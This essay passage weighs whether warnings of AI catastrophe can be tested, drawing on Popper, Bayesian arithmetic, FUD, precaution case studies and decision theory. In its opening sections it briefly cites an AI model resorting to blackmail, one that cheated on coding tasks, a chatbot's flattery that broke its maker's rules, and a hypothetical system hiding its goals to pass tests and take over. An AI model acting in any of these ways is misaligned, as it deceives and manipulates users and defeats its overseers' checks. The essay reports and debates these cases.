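Barnett and colleagues also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory explains evidence only after it arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares were arguing about the dangers of AI well before large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, appeared. According to the critics, the two neither foresaw language models nor predicted that systems this capable would be so easy to make friendly, but have always maintained that their theory was compatible with the new facts. The critics conclude that the two either reinterpreted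 their old claims or had made claims vague enough to fit anything.

The book argues that friendly behaviour is weak evidence about a chatbot's motives, because its makers trained it to behave that way and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Barnett and colleagues compare this with suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies are consistent with both generosity and a plan to poison everyone, but nobody takes the second explanation seriously without specific evidence of murderous intent.

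This is a fair standard, and it doesn't require anyone to wait for the disaster. But parts of the essay seem inconsistent with calling the theory "unfalsifiable". Barnett and colleagues say the theory would most naturally predict that people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. They also go through six kinds of incident that Yudkowsky and Soares cite as evidence of alien motives, including a model that resorted to blackmail and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and conclude that all six fit human-like motives better. If the evidence can favour a rival theory, then this one is testable and is doing badly.

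The two complaints are compatible if the theory once made predictions and its defenders have since explained away the failures. Norton describes dowsing, the search for underground water with a stick, in this way. Field tests have repeatedly refuted it, and dowsers find an excuse each time. To show that Yudkowsky and Soares have done the same, a critic would need to quote an earlier prediction and the later excuse. The two examples in the essay are things they failed to foresee, which counts against their skill as forecasters but does not refute a prediction they made.

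### Cookies and Ponzi schemes

Yudkowsky had answered a similar charge before the essay appeared. *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, from March 2024, imagines a spokesman for a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with the money of later ones. Everyone who has withdrawn money after two years has received 144 per cent of what they put in, and the spokesman calls this pure observation. A sceptic suspects fraud but cannot say whether the scheme will collapse within the next two years. The spokesman replies that his own claim is bold and testable, while the sceptic's is unfalsifiable.

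The sceptic replies that if the chance of a collapse is 50 per cent, saying that the chance is zero is no more scientific just because that claim could be proved wrong. Suppose one person thinks a coin is fair and another thinks it always lands heads. A single toss can refute only the second person, but that is no reason to believe him. The sceptic also points out that both an honest manager and a fraudulent one would pay the early investors. To predict future payments from past ones, the spokesman needs a theory about the manager, just as the sceptic does.

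This is a good answer to anyone who treats the more easily refuted claim as the more credible one, but it doesn't support the warner's own theory. In both the cookie and Ponzi examples, generous behaviour fits an innocent explanation and a sinister one. We trust the colleague and distrust the manager because we already know that poisoners are extremely rare among colleagues, and so are managers who really earn 20 per cent every year. Nobody has comparable experience of machines more capable than people, so neither analogy settles which explanation of a friendly chatbot to prefer. Yudkowsky thinks the two sides have to argue this out from what they know about the world, which is close to his critics' demand for a theory with evidence behind it.

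In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply to the Mechanize essay on the forum LessWrong, S.K. argues that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so the absence of attempts is unsurprising. S.K. also cites behaviour in present systems that fits the theory. For example, GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, flattered its users although this violated its maker's published rules. It also had a strange fixation on spirals, which S.K. argues is hard to describe as a human motive. These are the kind of observations that the critics asked for, but the theory's defenders collected them afterwards instead of predicting them.

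Another reply came from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, below a copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues. The commenter argued that logical arguments are evidence too, and that objecting to the lack of empirical evidence misses the point, because some forms of deception require a very capable system and we should not expect to find them in weak ones. This is partly right, but an argument is only as good as its premises. Some of the premises here concern how training shapes a system's goals, which researchers can study in existing systems.

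Someone who warns that an AI system is dangerous can consistently treat bad behaviour as strong evidence and good behaviour as weak evidence, but cannot treat good behaviour as no evidence at all. Suppose a test would expose a plot 5 per cent of the time if the system were dangerous, and would give a false alarm 1 per cent of the time if it were safe. An alarm multiplies the odds that the system is dangerous by five, while a clean result multiplies them by 95/99, or about 0.96. After fifty clean results, if the tests are independent, the odds have fallen to about an eighth of what they were. The warner can reply that the tests are not independent, because a system that is hiding its goals would pass all fifty for the same reason, but should then say what kind of test such a system would fail.

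### When one side makes itself the default

In 2017 the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström used the word "vulgopopperian" to describe someone who misuses Popper in a common way. Vulgopopperians know a little of Popper's philosophy and like the asymmetry in the swan example. When two hypotheses are both open, they find some asymmetry that places nearly the whole burden of proof on the hypothesis they dislike. They then take the other to be true until someone conclusively proves the one they dislike.

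Häggström had in mind two colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, who had criticised his book on future technologies at a seminar the year before. All three agreed that superintelligence is possible in principle, but they disagreed about whether human technology could reach it by 2100. On Häggström's account, his colleagues treated a superintelligent machine like a black swan, requiring anyone who thought it was within reach to produce one and dismissing anything less as showing a "mere logical possibility".

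He then imagines an opponent who makes the same kind of argument in reverse. This opponent says that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be some definite obstacle, such as a mathematical proof that no method of finding it beats blind search. Since nobody has shown such an obstacle, the opponent concludes, we must assume that superintelligence is coming. Häggström considers this view exactly as arbitrary as his colleagues' view.

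The same objection applies to claims of safety. "Advanced AI will be safe" is no easier to test in advance than "advanced AI will be catastrophic", since the decisive test of both is what happens when someone builds it. People who give assurances can also reconcile them with any result. If a model behaves well, that confirms the assurance, and if it behaves badly, the engineers will fix it in the next version. Barnett and colleagues expect such fixes to work because developers have made successive models more controllable, but this reasoning also relies on a theory that connects weak systems to strong ones. Ignorance does not support the assurance either. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* is named after the mistake of inferring from total uncertainty that all will be well.

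Dubhashi objected that nobody can consider every crazy scenario, such as a particle collider creating a black hole that destroys the world. Häggström answered that physicists had published strong arguments that the probability of a collider disaster is small, and that nobody had done the equivalent for AI. This answer seems reasonable for dangers that have some evidence behind them. It would not oblige anyone to publish a rebuttal of the fear about Sandin's bow tie, because by Hansson's test that fear is no more plausible than its opposite. Equal treatment means asking both sides for reasons, which does not require giving both hypotheses a probability of one half.

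A rule can also put the burden of proof on one side for practical purposes, as the Wingspread statement does with the companies that propose an activity. A law of that kind settles who must pay for the studies and what happens in the meantime, but not what anyone should believe.

### Testable against one rival and not another

Whether a warning can be tested also depends on which alternative the critic has in mind. Suppose one doctor thinks a drug builds up in the liver and will eventually destroy it, while a second thinks the drug leaves the body within a day. A blood test will show which of them is wrong. A third doctor agrees that the drug builds up but thinks the liver can tolerate it. The first and third doctors expect the same results from blood tests and liver scans until the damage begins, so the first doctor's warning cannot yet be tested against the third doctor's view.

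The AI dispute is roughly in this position. Events could settle the disagreement between someone who expected AI systems to become general-purpose agents and someone who expected them to remain narrow tools. But a pessimist and an optimist may both expect powerful agents and disagree only about whether they will turn out friendly. As long as the two make the same predictions, their views are equally untestable against each other. They can still compare their arguments, their assumptions and how well each theory explains other things.

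But this does not excuse every warning. "The drug may or may not damage the liver" cannot be tested against any rival claim, because it predicts nothing that a rival could dispute. A more confident warning also needs more support. A doctor who says only that the drug might be dangerous needs little more than a reason for doubt, but one who is 99 per cent sure that it will kill must understand a good deal about how it works, and that understanding should lead to other predictions that people can check. An astronomer who announces that an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, can also say where to point a telescope tonight. Yudkowsky offers a counterexample: we can be sure that a person running blindly towards the edge of a cliff will fall, without being able to say whether it will happen within five seconds. That is true, but we are sure of the fall because we have seen a great many things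 fall.

### What three safe doses prove

Warnings also lose credibility when they are repeated. The blogger Scott Alexander gave an example in a post carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024). A patient wants to try an experimental drug at 100 mg. His doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe. He takes it and is fine. The doctor warns him again before he takes 250 mg and again before he takes 500 mg, but neither dose harms him. He decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that if something will happen eventually, saying "maybe now" too early is not a failed prediction.

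Alexander gives no probabilities, but the same three safe doses can mean quite different things depending on which probabilities we assume. Suppose first that the drug becomes deadly at some threshold, which is equally likely to be any of the four doses or none of them. Each of these five possibilities then has a one in five chance. If the patient survives 100 mg, one possibility is ruled out and the other four each have a one in four chance. The chance that the next dose kills him therefore rises from 20 per cent to 25 after the first safe dose, 33 after the second and 50 after the third.

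Now suppose the doctor starts out 90 per cent sure that none of the doses is dangerous, and divides the other 10 per cent equally among the four doses. After three safe doses, only "1000 mg" at 2.5 and "none" at 90 remain, so the chance that the last dose kills is 2.5/92.5, or 2.7 per cent, hardly more than the original 2.5. The doctor's confidence that the drug is safe at all four doses has risen from 90 to 97.3 per cent.

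The third model has no threshold. Every use carries the same unknown chance of harm, whatever the dose. At the start, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability of *n* safe uses in a row is then 1/(*n* + 1), and the probability that the next one does harm is 1/(*n* + 2). This second probability falls from 1/2 before any use to 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 after one, two and three safe uses.

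| Assumption | Chance of harm at 100 mg | At 250 mg, if 100 was safe | At 500 mg, if 250 was safe | At 1000 mg, if 500 was safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold equally likely to be any of the four doses or none | 20% | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 90% that no dose is harmful, 2.5% for each dose | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Same unknown chance of harm at every use | 50% | 33% | 25% | 20% |

The first and last rows contain the same four numbers in opposite order, although the patient has had the same experience in both. He is reasoning as in the last row, where every safe use is a reason to relax. That would make sense if he took 100 mg every day, but it makes much less sense when each dose is larger than any he has tried.

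Even in the first row, though, the safe doses are partly good news, because they also raise from 20 to 50 per cent the chance that the drug is harmless at all four doses. The next dose becomes more dangerous while the whole series looks safer, because the remaining danger is concentrated in fewer doses.

Alexander is right that the doctor has not been refuted, but the safe doses are still some evidence against the doctor. How much they count depends on what the doctor said. On the assumptions of the first row, the chance of three safe doses was 40 per cent. A sceptic who thought the drug harmless would have put it at 100 per cent, so the result favours the sceptic by a factor of 2.5. If the doctor had instead said before every dose that it was 90 per cent certain to kill, the chance of three safe doses would have been one in a thousand, and the patient would have had good reason to doubt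 the doctor.

Alexander's lesson also needs a limit, or someone could keep warning "maybe now" for ever. Suppose an engineer is 99 per cent sure that a dam will fail within the next thousand days, with every day equally likely. One uneventful day should hardly change her mind. If the dam is still standing after 990 days, she should be only about 50 per cent sure that it will fail in the remaining ten, but the chance that it fails the next day has risen from about 0.1 to about 5 per cent. Residents should therefore still take her warning seriously on day 991, even though she should be less confident than she was at the start. She can make this calculation only because she named a period. If she had said only that the dam would fail one day, no number of safe days would count against her warning.

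### What a warner owes, and what an assurer owes

Yudkowsky's own *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* recommends asking what a belief leads us to expect and, better still, what must not happen if it is true. A belief that is compatible with any outcome gives us no information about the world. A warning can meet this standard even if the disaster itself cannot be tested in advance, but the warner should be able to answer three questions.

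- *How would the harm come about?* The doctor should say that the drug builds up in the liver, for example, and not just that new drugs can be dangerous. A stated mechanism also shows whether the danger has a threshold or is the same at every use, and therefore which row of the table applies.
- *What should we see before then?* If the drug is damaging the liver, certain enzymes in the blood should rise well before it fails. The doctor should name the enzymes and the dose before the patient takes it, so that nobody can fit the explanation to the result.
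- *What would make you less worried?* The doctor might agree to withdraw the warning about 1000 mg if the enzymes are still normal at 500 mg. If the harm would come without any early signs, the doctor should say so and explain why, and should be less confident as a result.

A warning that fails on the second question may still deserve attention, since some harms occur without early signs. The case for it then has to rest on the evidence for the mechanism. A warning that fails on all three questions gives a decision-maker no basis for a decision.

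The company that sells the drug should answer the same questions, and pointing out that no patient has died so far does not answer any of them. It should explain why the liver can cope with the drug, what the blood tests will show if the company is right, and which result would make it stop the trial.

Both sides of the AI dispute have answered only in part. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a mechanism, but critics still want them to say which findings in present systems would reduce their alarm. Barnett and colleagues think the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and cheating on assigned tasks. They could say in advance which new behaviour, in which kind of test, would persuade them to count a takeover among those risks.

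## How much does a warning count if its source has an interest, and how often have warnings been right?

Someone who answers all three questions may still profit from the alarm. Critics who call a warning "FUD" usually have this kind of motive in mind, and the term began as a complaint about a company's sales methods.

### From IBM's salesmen to the critics of technology

Gene Amdahl, an engineer who had left IBM to found a rival computer company, gave the phrase "fear, uncertainty and doubt" its present meaning in about 1975. According to the entry *FUD* in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, he was describing the worries that IBM's sales staff planted in customers who were considering buying from him. The sales staff promised good things to customers who stayed with IBM and hinted that competitors' machines would fare badly. Such hints work without making any claim that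 a customer could check.

After 1990, people increasingly used the term FUD about Microsoft. Caldera, which owned a competitor to Microsoft's operating system, sued in 1996, alleging among other things that Microsoft had used FUD to scare customers away from the competing system. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, cites internal memos in which Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives admitted that the competing product was better. Microsoft settled in 2000 for $280 million. This was a definite accusation, with a seller, a victim and documents showing what the seller really believed.

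The word later became much broader. Florêncio, Herley and Shostack (2016), in *FUD*, apply it in computer security to any "non-falsifiable claims that promote fear, uncertainty or doubt". This definition requires neither a competitor nor dishonesty, so a sincere person can spread FUD. One of their examples is the claim that cybercrime costs a trillion dollars a year. In response, they ask who exactly lost the money and where all the cybercrime billionaires are.

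Florêncio and his co-authors explain the spread of such figures using an account of "mythical numbers" by Peter Reuter, who studied drug and crime statistics. A number tends to become inflated when one group benefits from a high figure and no group benefits from a low or accurate one. Police budgets, for example, depend on high estimates of crime. Florêncio and his co-authors think computer security has the same problem, unlike global warming or genetically modified food, where there are lobbies on both sides. They add that well-meant exaggeration does harm because if people inflate one threat tenfold and another a thousandfold, the first looks small, and nobody can tell which deserves the money.

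By 2016 the word was being used in the argument about AI. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collected dozens of labels that sceptics have attached to concern about AI, including "alarmism", "technopanic" and "mendacious FUD". His bibliography traces "mendacious FUD" to a blog post by the writer Adam Elkus, dated 27 April 2016. A week earlier, in the *Slate* essay *How to Be Good*, Elkus (2016) had argued that nobody can teach human values to an AI system, and had criticised the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Conn (2016) replied on 26 April in *When AI Journalism Goes Bad*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. She said that Elkus had taken Russell's remarks out of context and that his article "unnecessarily increases fears" about AI. The title and date of Elkus's post, *A Rebuttal to a Rebuttal on AI Values*, suggest that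 he was answering her.

The quarrel was mainly about whose values a machine should follow. Matt Scherer, in the Future of Life Institute's *Too smart for our own good?*, thought Elkus and Russell probably disagreed less than Elkus believed. The phrase is therefore poor evidence that a critic examined the predictions of catastrophe and found them dishonest, although Yampolskiy's list makes it look that way.

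### Danger as advertising

Kherroubi Garcia makes a more developed accusation against the companies that build AI. He argues that the tactic has changed twice since Amdahl's day. IBM's salesmen cast doubt on a competitor's product. Later, companies undermined competitors by announcing superior products of their own that were late or never appeared. Now, he says, AI companies advertise the danger of their own products. He quotes OpenAI's announcement in February 2019 that it was withholding its text generator GPT-2 because of "concerns about malicious applications". He also cites Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic set up a consortium at the same time to prepare the cybersecurity industry for the threat. He thinks such announcements are meant to show that only the company that built the dangerous product can be trusted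 to manage it, and even to help regulate it.

This could well happen. A company that warns its product is dangerously powerful is also saying that it is powerful, and a government that lacks technical staff will probably ask the companies for advice. But the column's evidence about motives consists of public statements, which a sincere company might also have made, whereas Caldera had memos. One of the quotations comes from the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and the institute is not an AI company.

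Kherroubi Garcia concludes that people should see the companies' alarming statements only as a way to manufacture trust. If no statement or action could count against this view, it has the same fault as an untestable warning. He could make it testable by saying what a sincere company would do differently. One possible test is whether a company gives up revenue, and AI companies have paused or held back some releases at a cost to themselves.

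Yampolskiy expects AI developers to deny the danger because their careers, funding and share options depend on unobstructed development. He compares them to tobacco and oil companies, which denied the dangers of their own products. He also admits to a bias, because as an AI safety researcher he would benefit if his field flourished.

Both accounts may be true of the same company. It may gain from talk of a remote and dramatic danger, which makes its product sound impressive, but lose from talk of a specific defect that would force it to withdraw the product. So when a source has an interest, we need to know which warnings that interest would encourage and which it would suppress.

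### Doubt as a way to delay regulation

The opposite tactic is better documented. In 1993 Philip Morris set up a coalition for "sound science" that existed mainly to spread doubt about the harm from passive smoking, which scientists had already documented well. The coalition only had to keep officials waiting for full proof of harm, without proving that passive smoking was harmless.

Tobacco companies had used this method since the 1950s, when they disputed the link between smoking and cancer. Other industries later used it in disputes over acid rain, global warming and toxic chemicals. ExxonMobil's own scientists confirmed that the climate was changing while the company expressed doubt in its publicity campaigns.

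Doubt favours whoever gains if nothing changes. It helped IBM's salesmen because unsure customers stay with the supplier they know, and the tobacco lobby because an unsure government leaves cigarettes on sale. Under a rule like the Wingspread statement, which requires the proponent to prove safety, a new product stays off the market until the proof is in, so doubt helps its opponents. Either side can therefore have an interest in spreading uncertainty, depending on what the law allows in the meantime.

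People can resist a warning for reasons other than money. The European Environment Agency blames vested interests for much of the opposition to precaution, but it also describes scientists who are too attached to established theories and wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm.

### What an interest does to the evidence

Suppose one in ten products of a certain kind is dangerous. A campaign group that raises money by alarming people announces that a particular one is dangerous. From the group's past behaviour, we estimate that it would say so 95 per cent of the time if the product were dangerous and 80 per cent of the time if it were harmless.

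Out of 1,000 such products, 100 are dangerous, and the group warns about 95 of them. It also warns about 720 of the 900 harmless ones. Of its 815 warnings, 95 are correct, so a warning raises the probability that a product is dangerous only from 10 per cent to 11.7 per cent.

Suppose the warning comes from the manufacturer's head of safety, who may lose her job for giving it. She would speak up 50 per cent of the time if the product were dangerous and 5 per cent of the time if it were harmless. She therefore warns about 50 of 100 dangerous products and 45 of 900 harmless ones, so 50 of her 95 warnings, or 52.6 per cent, are correct.

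The strength of a warning as evidence depends on the ratio between how often the source warns about dangerous products and how often it warns about safe ones. For the group the ratio is 95 to 80, or about 1.2, and for the head of safety it is 50 to 5, or 10. She misses half of the dangerous products, so she can't be relied on to catch them, but a warning from her is strong evidence of danger.

| Source | Warns if dangerous | Warns if harmless | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
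|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign group that gains from alarm | 95% | 80% | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Head of safety who loses by warning | 50% | 5% | 52.6% | 5.5% |
| Company that warns for publicity, whatever the facts | 95% | 95% | 10% | 10% |

The last row shows Kherroubi Garcia's accusation taken to its limit, where a company would issue the same warning whether or not its product was dangerous. The warning is then not evidence either way, and the chance of danger stays at 10 per cent. So "they would say that anyway" is not a reason to conclude that there is no danger. A warning is evidence of safety only if the source warns more often about harmless products than about dangerous ones. This could happen if, for instance, a company boasts about the dangers of weak products and keeps quiet about real hazards. But a critic who believes this needs evidence beyond the fact that the company gains from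 publicity.

The final column shows that the campaign group's silence about a product it has examined is better evidence of safety than the head of safety's silence, because the group complains about nearly everything.

Assurances from interested sources deserve the same discount. If a manufacturer calls 95 per cent of its harmless products and 80 per cent of its dangerous ones safe, its assurance lowers the chance that a product is dangerous only from 10 per cent to 8.6 per cent.

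Weak warnings can add up if they are independent. If ten groups like the one in the first row investigated the product separately and all warned, the chance of danger would rise to about 38 per cent. If nine had just repeated the tenth, it would stay at 11.7 per cent. Florêncio and colleagues observe that bad numbers come to look like a consensus when people repeat them, and they suggest asking where a number came from and how anyone would measure it.

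These calculations are for someone who knows only who gave the warning. Often we can also examine the reasons. In *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied to the suggestion that people who worry about AI look like cranks by saying that "argument screens off evidence from authority". Looking like a crank is a useful first clue, but it matters much less once we have heard the person's arguments. Similarly, if the campaign group publishes a sound experiment that anyone can repeat, its need for donations hardly matters.

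This is true but incomplete, because an interested source can choose which evidence to show. A manufacturer might publish three favorable studies and withhold four unfavorable ones, and a reader could check the published studies without learning about the others. Outsiders also cannot repeat a test on an AI model that its developer has not released. The source's motive therefore matters most when other people cannot inspect the evidence.

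### Warnings that governments ignored

The starting figure of one in ten was invented. A real figure would have to come from the record of past warnings, and the best-known study of that record is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. The 2001 volume contains 14 case studies, including benzene, asbestos, the hormone DES, acid rain and mad cow disease. The 2013 volume brought the total to 34 and added some disputes that are still open, such as that over mobile phones.

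Each case study addresses roughly the same questions, listed in slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (CHE, 2013): when the first plausible warning came, where the knowledge behind it came from, what society did with it, and what the advantages and disadvantages of acting or not acting were. In most cases, people had a warning and took no preventive action. Hansen and Tickner call these cases "false negatives" in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume.

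The agency chose known harms to find out whether governments could have prevented them, so its cases can't show how often warnings are right. If there had been 1,000 warnings, a researcher who started with 14 known disasters and looked back for the first warning of each would find 14 correct warnings, whether 30 or 900 of the 1,000 were correct.

Hindsight also makes the early warnings look clearer than they were. Now that we know what asbestos does, we can easily pick out the 1898 report as the first credible one. An official in 1898 would have had to pick it out from all the other reports of the time, without knowing which would turn out to matter.

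### How many alarms were false?

Critics of precaution expect it to produce many "false positives", meaning regulations against dangers that are minor or don't exist. To test this, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged false positives. They accepted a case only if a government had regulated as a precaution and the regulation later turned out to be unnecessary. Four cases met both conditions: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and measures against saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease.

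The swine flu case shows the harm a false positive can do. The American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and some of them developed a paralysing nerve disease. Hansen and Tickner classified the other 84 cases as real risks, unresolved questions, alarms that no government had acted on, or choices between one risk and another. They concluded that false positives are rare compared with false negatives, and that fear of false positives is no reason to avoid precaution.

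Four out of 88, or about 5 per cent, is the share of critics' accusations that met the study's test, so it does not show that 95 per cent of warnings are right. The test also excludes false alarms that governments ignored. This is reasonable in a study of regulation, but anyone who wants to know how reliable warnings are would have to count those alarms too, and there may be a great many. The unresolved cases may yet prove to be real risks or false alarms. An agency that favours precaution published the count, so the discount for interested sources applies to it too, at least until a reader has checked the classifications.

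The two samples also leave out two kinds of case, as the following table shows.

| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| **The government acted** | Harm prevented, sometimes mistaken for a false alarm | Hansen and Tickner's four cases |
| **The government did not act** | Most of the *Late lessons* cases | Ignored alarms, most of them probably forgotten |

Successful precautions are hard to count because they prevent the harm that would have shown they were needed. If engineers strengthen a dam and it survives the next flood, nobody can directly observe whether the old dam would have burst. To estimate how often warnings are right, researchers would have to list warnings before anyone knew the outcomes and then follow every one. Even then, they would need to research separately what would have happened without the successful precautions.

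### The deaths after Japan's nuclear shutdown

A precaution can also do harm when the danger is real. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan shut down all its other reactors and replaced their output with fossil fuels, which raised electricity prices. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that households responded to the higher prices by using less electricity, and that more people died in very cold weather as a result. They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths in the country's 21 largest cities between 2011 and 2014, and concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself.

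Death certificates don't list electricity prices as a cause, so the figure comes from a statistical comparison. Its accuracy depends on how well the analysis separated the effect of prices from everything else that changed after 2011. The figure also reflects a single, drastic measure, so it is little evidence of how much harm precautions usually do.

Comparing the deaths attributed to the shutdown with those from the 2011 accident also doesn't settle whether the shutdown was a mistake, because the shutdown was meant to prevent another accident. If it removed a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would have killed 20,000 people, it saved 2,000 lives on average, more than the 1,280 deaths attributed to it. If the chance was 1 per cent, it saved 200. The government might also have prevented some of the 1,280 deaths without reopening the reactors, by helping people pay for heating.

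## Can a probability be put on a danger without precedent?

Whether Japan's shutdown saved lives depends on how likely a second accident was. Engineers can estimate that roughly from the record of other reactors, but a danger that has never occurred has no such record. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen and the blogger Scott Alexander disagreed about what this implies for AI.

Cowen (2023) argues in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radical technology. He notes that nobody had any real idea what changes printing would bring, yet it was good that people went ahead with it. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely, including one in which AI kills everyone, and he concludes that we should go ahead with AI. Alexander replies in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that this amounts to saying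 that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy and says he had trouble finding a stronger version of Cowen's case.

Cowen makes a stronger version of the argument in a passage that Alexander does not quote. He imagines someone asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land, and answers that staying on the ground is not an option. In his view, the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so people will face radical uncertainty with or without AI. With AI, they at least get something in return. If the unknown dangers of having AI and of not having it cancel out, the choice can rest on the known benefits.

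This argument works only if the unknown dangers are about equal. That is a judgement about probabilities, which a radical agnostic has no basis for making. A passenger in a burning terminal might be right to board a doubtful plane, but only after comparing the risk from the fire with the risk of a crash. Cowen is also not agnostic about everything, since he expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably and rules out international cooperation.

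He gives another reason in the interview announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), arguing that the worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state. This is worth weighing as a possible harm of precaution, but it is not evidence of how large the danger is.

Some kinds of danger are also easier to predict than others. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* points out that engineers can predict quite confidently that a certain reactor design might melt down, even though the long-term effects of a technology are hard to predict. Cowen's historical examples are mostly about effects on society, while much of the worry about AI is about technical failure.

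### Base rates, scenarios and missing evidence

Alexander considered three arguments that might lead from "we cannot know" to "it is unlikely", and tested them on an imaginary case in which astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth.

One argument appeals to base rates, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none has killed everyone. But Alexander also counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species arose from an older one, and he says the newcomer wiped out its predecessor every time. This count is loose, since a species can also disappear by evolving into the next. The estimate depends heavily on which cases are treated as similar. The model from the drug example, in which every value of the unknown chance starts out equally likely, gives a 1 in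 102 chance (about 1 per cent) that the next invention kills everyone, but a 13 in 14 chance (about 93 per cent) that the next more intelligent species wipes out its predecessor. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI is more like a printing press or a new species, and people have to argue that from what they know about AI.

Another argument relies on counting scenarios, but Alexander objects that the scenarios are not equally specific or equally likely. If someone lists a hundred possibilities, such as that the aliens are traders, missionaries, scientists or long dead, and one of them is "they kill us all", the chance of extinction seems to be 1 per cent. But anyone can halve that figure by adding another hundred harmless stories, or raise it by splitting "they kill us all" into thirty different methods. Cowen may well be right that every specific scenario is unlikely, but if thirty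 of a hundred scenarios end in extinction and each has a 1 per cent chance, the chance of extinction is 30 per cent.

The remaining argument depends on treating a danger's probability as zero until someone proves the danger is real. Alexander recalls that early in the coronavirus pandemic, some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

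Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty is not much better founded. If we have no idea whether "bloxors are greeblic", he says, we should give it a probability of 50 per cent. But suppose that every bloxor must be greeblic, plurbic or frobic, and we have no idea which. The three cannot all have a 50 per cent chance. To get 50 per cent, we have to divide the possibilities into two and treat the halves as equally likely, which is the mistake he found in counting scenarios. He gives AI a 33 per cent chance of causing human extinction, and he must have based that number on his view of AI, because it cannot be derived from ignorance alone.

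### Ramsey and Savage against Knight and Keynes

Some philosophers and statisticians think that anyone who chooses consistently has a probability for such dangers, even if she can't say where it comes from. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in 1926 that we can measure a person's degree of belief by the bets she would accept. Suppose a regulator would pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if a particular reactor has an accident this decade, and 60p for another that pays £1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends £1.20 and gets back £1 whatever happens. She can avoid a guaranteed loss like this only if her prices obey the rules of probability.

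In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage extended the idea from bets to choices in general. He showed that a person whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if she had assigned a probability to every possible state of the world and picked the option with the highest expected value, measured by how much she values the outcomes. One condition is that she can compare any two options. Another, the sure-thing principle, implies that if two options have the same result in some event, that event should not affect her choice between them.

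The theorem does not show that her probability is any good. One regulator may act as if the chance of an accident were 1 per cent and another as if it were 90 per cent, and both can be consistent.

In 1921, two economists denied that all ignorance can be expressed as a numerical probability. Frank Knight separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. An insurer can count house fires, but someone founding a new kind of business has few similar cases to count. John Maynard Keynes held that some probabilities have no numerical value and that we cannot always say which of two is larger. In 1937 he wrote that there was no scientific basis for calculating any probability for matters such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead.

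Followers of Savage are right that people still have to decide whether to open a copper mine, but the decision reveals very little about how likely they think a high copper price is. If a mine pays off whenever the chance of a high price is above 40 per cent, opening it shows only that the owner acts as if the chance were above 40 per cent, which she can do without having a number in mind.

### Ellsberg's urn

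In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, described a choice in which many sensible people break Savage's conditions. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random.

| Bet | Wins £100 if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | red | 1/3 |
| B | black | somewhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| C | red or yellow | somewhere from 1/3 to 1 |
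| D | black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people choose A over B, and most choose D over C, but no assignment of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who chooses A because she thinks it more likely to win must think red more likely than black. If she chooses D for the same reason, she must think "black or yellow" more likely than "red or yellow", and so black more likely than red. In Savage's terms, C and D are A and B with a prize for yellow added to each, so the yellow balls should make no difference to her choice.

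People who choose A and D do so because they know the chances in those two bets and not in the others. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason. Howard Raiffa, one of them, replied in 1961 that tossing a coin removes the problem. If we bet on black for heads and yellow for tails, our chance of winning is exactly one third however the sixty balls divide, which is as good as betting on red. His reply is clever for urns but doesn't help much with an untried technology, because a government cannot toss a coin to decide whether it would gain or lose from the disaster.

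### A range in place of a number

The middle way between the two camps is to use a set of probabilities. For the urn, the set covers every possible split of the sixty balls, so the chance of red is exactly one third and the chance of black is anything from zero to two thirds. A person who judges each bet by its lowest chance of winning will choose A and D, and her reasoning is not confused. She can also avoid the certain loss in Ramsey's example. A regulator, for example, might buy the accident ticket for up to 20p, sell it only for 70p or more, and decline to trade at prices in between.

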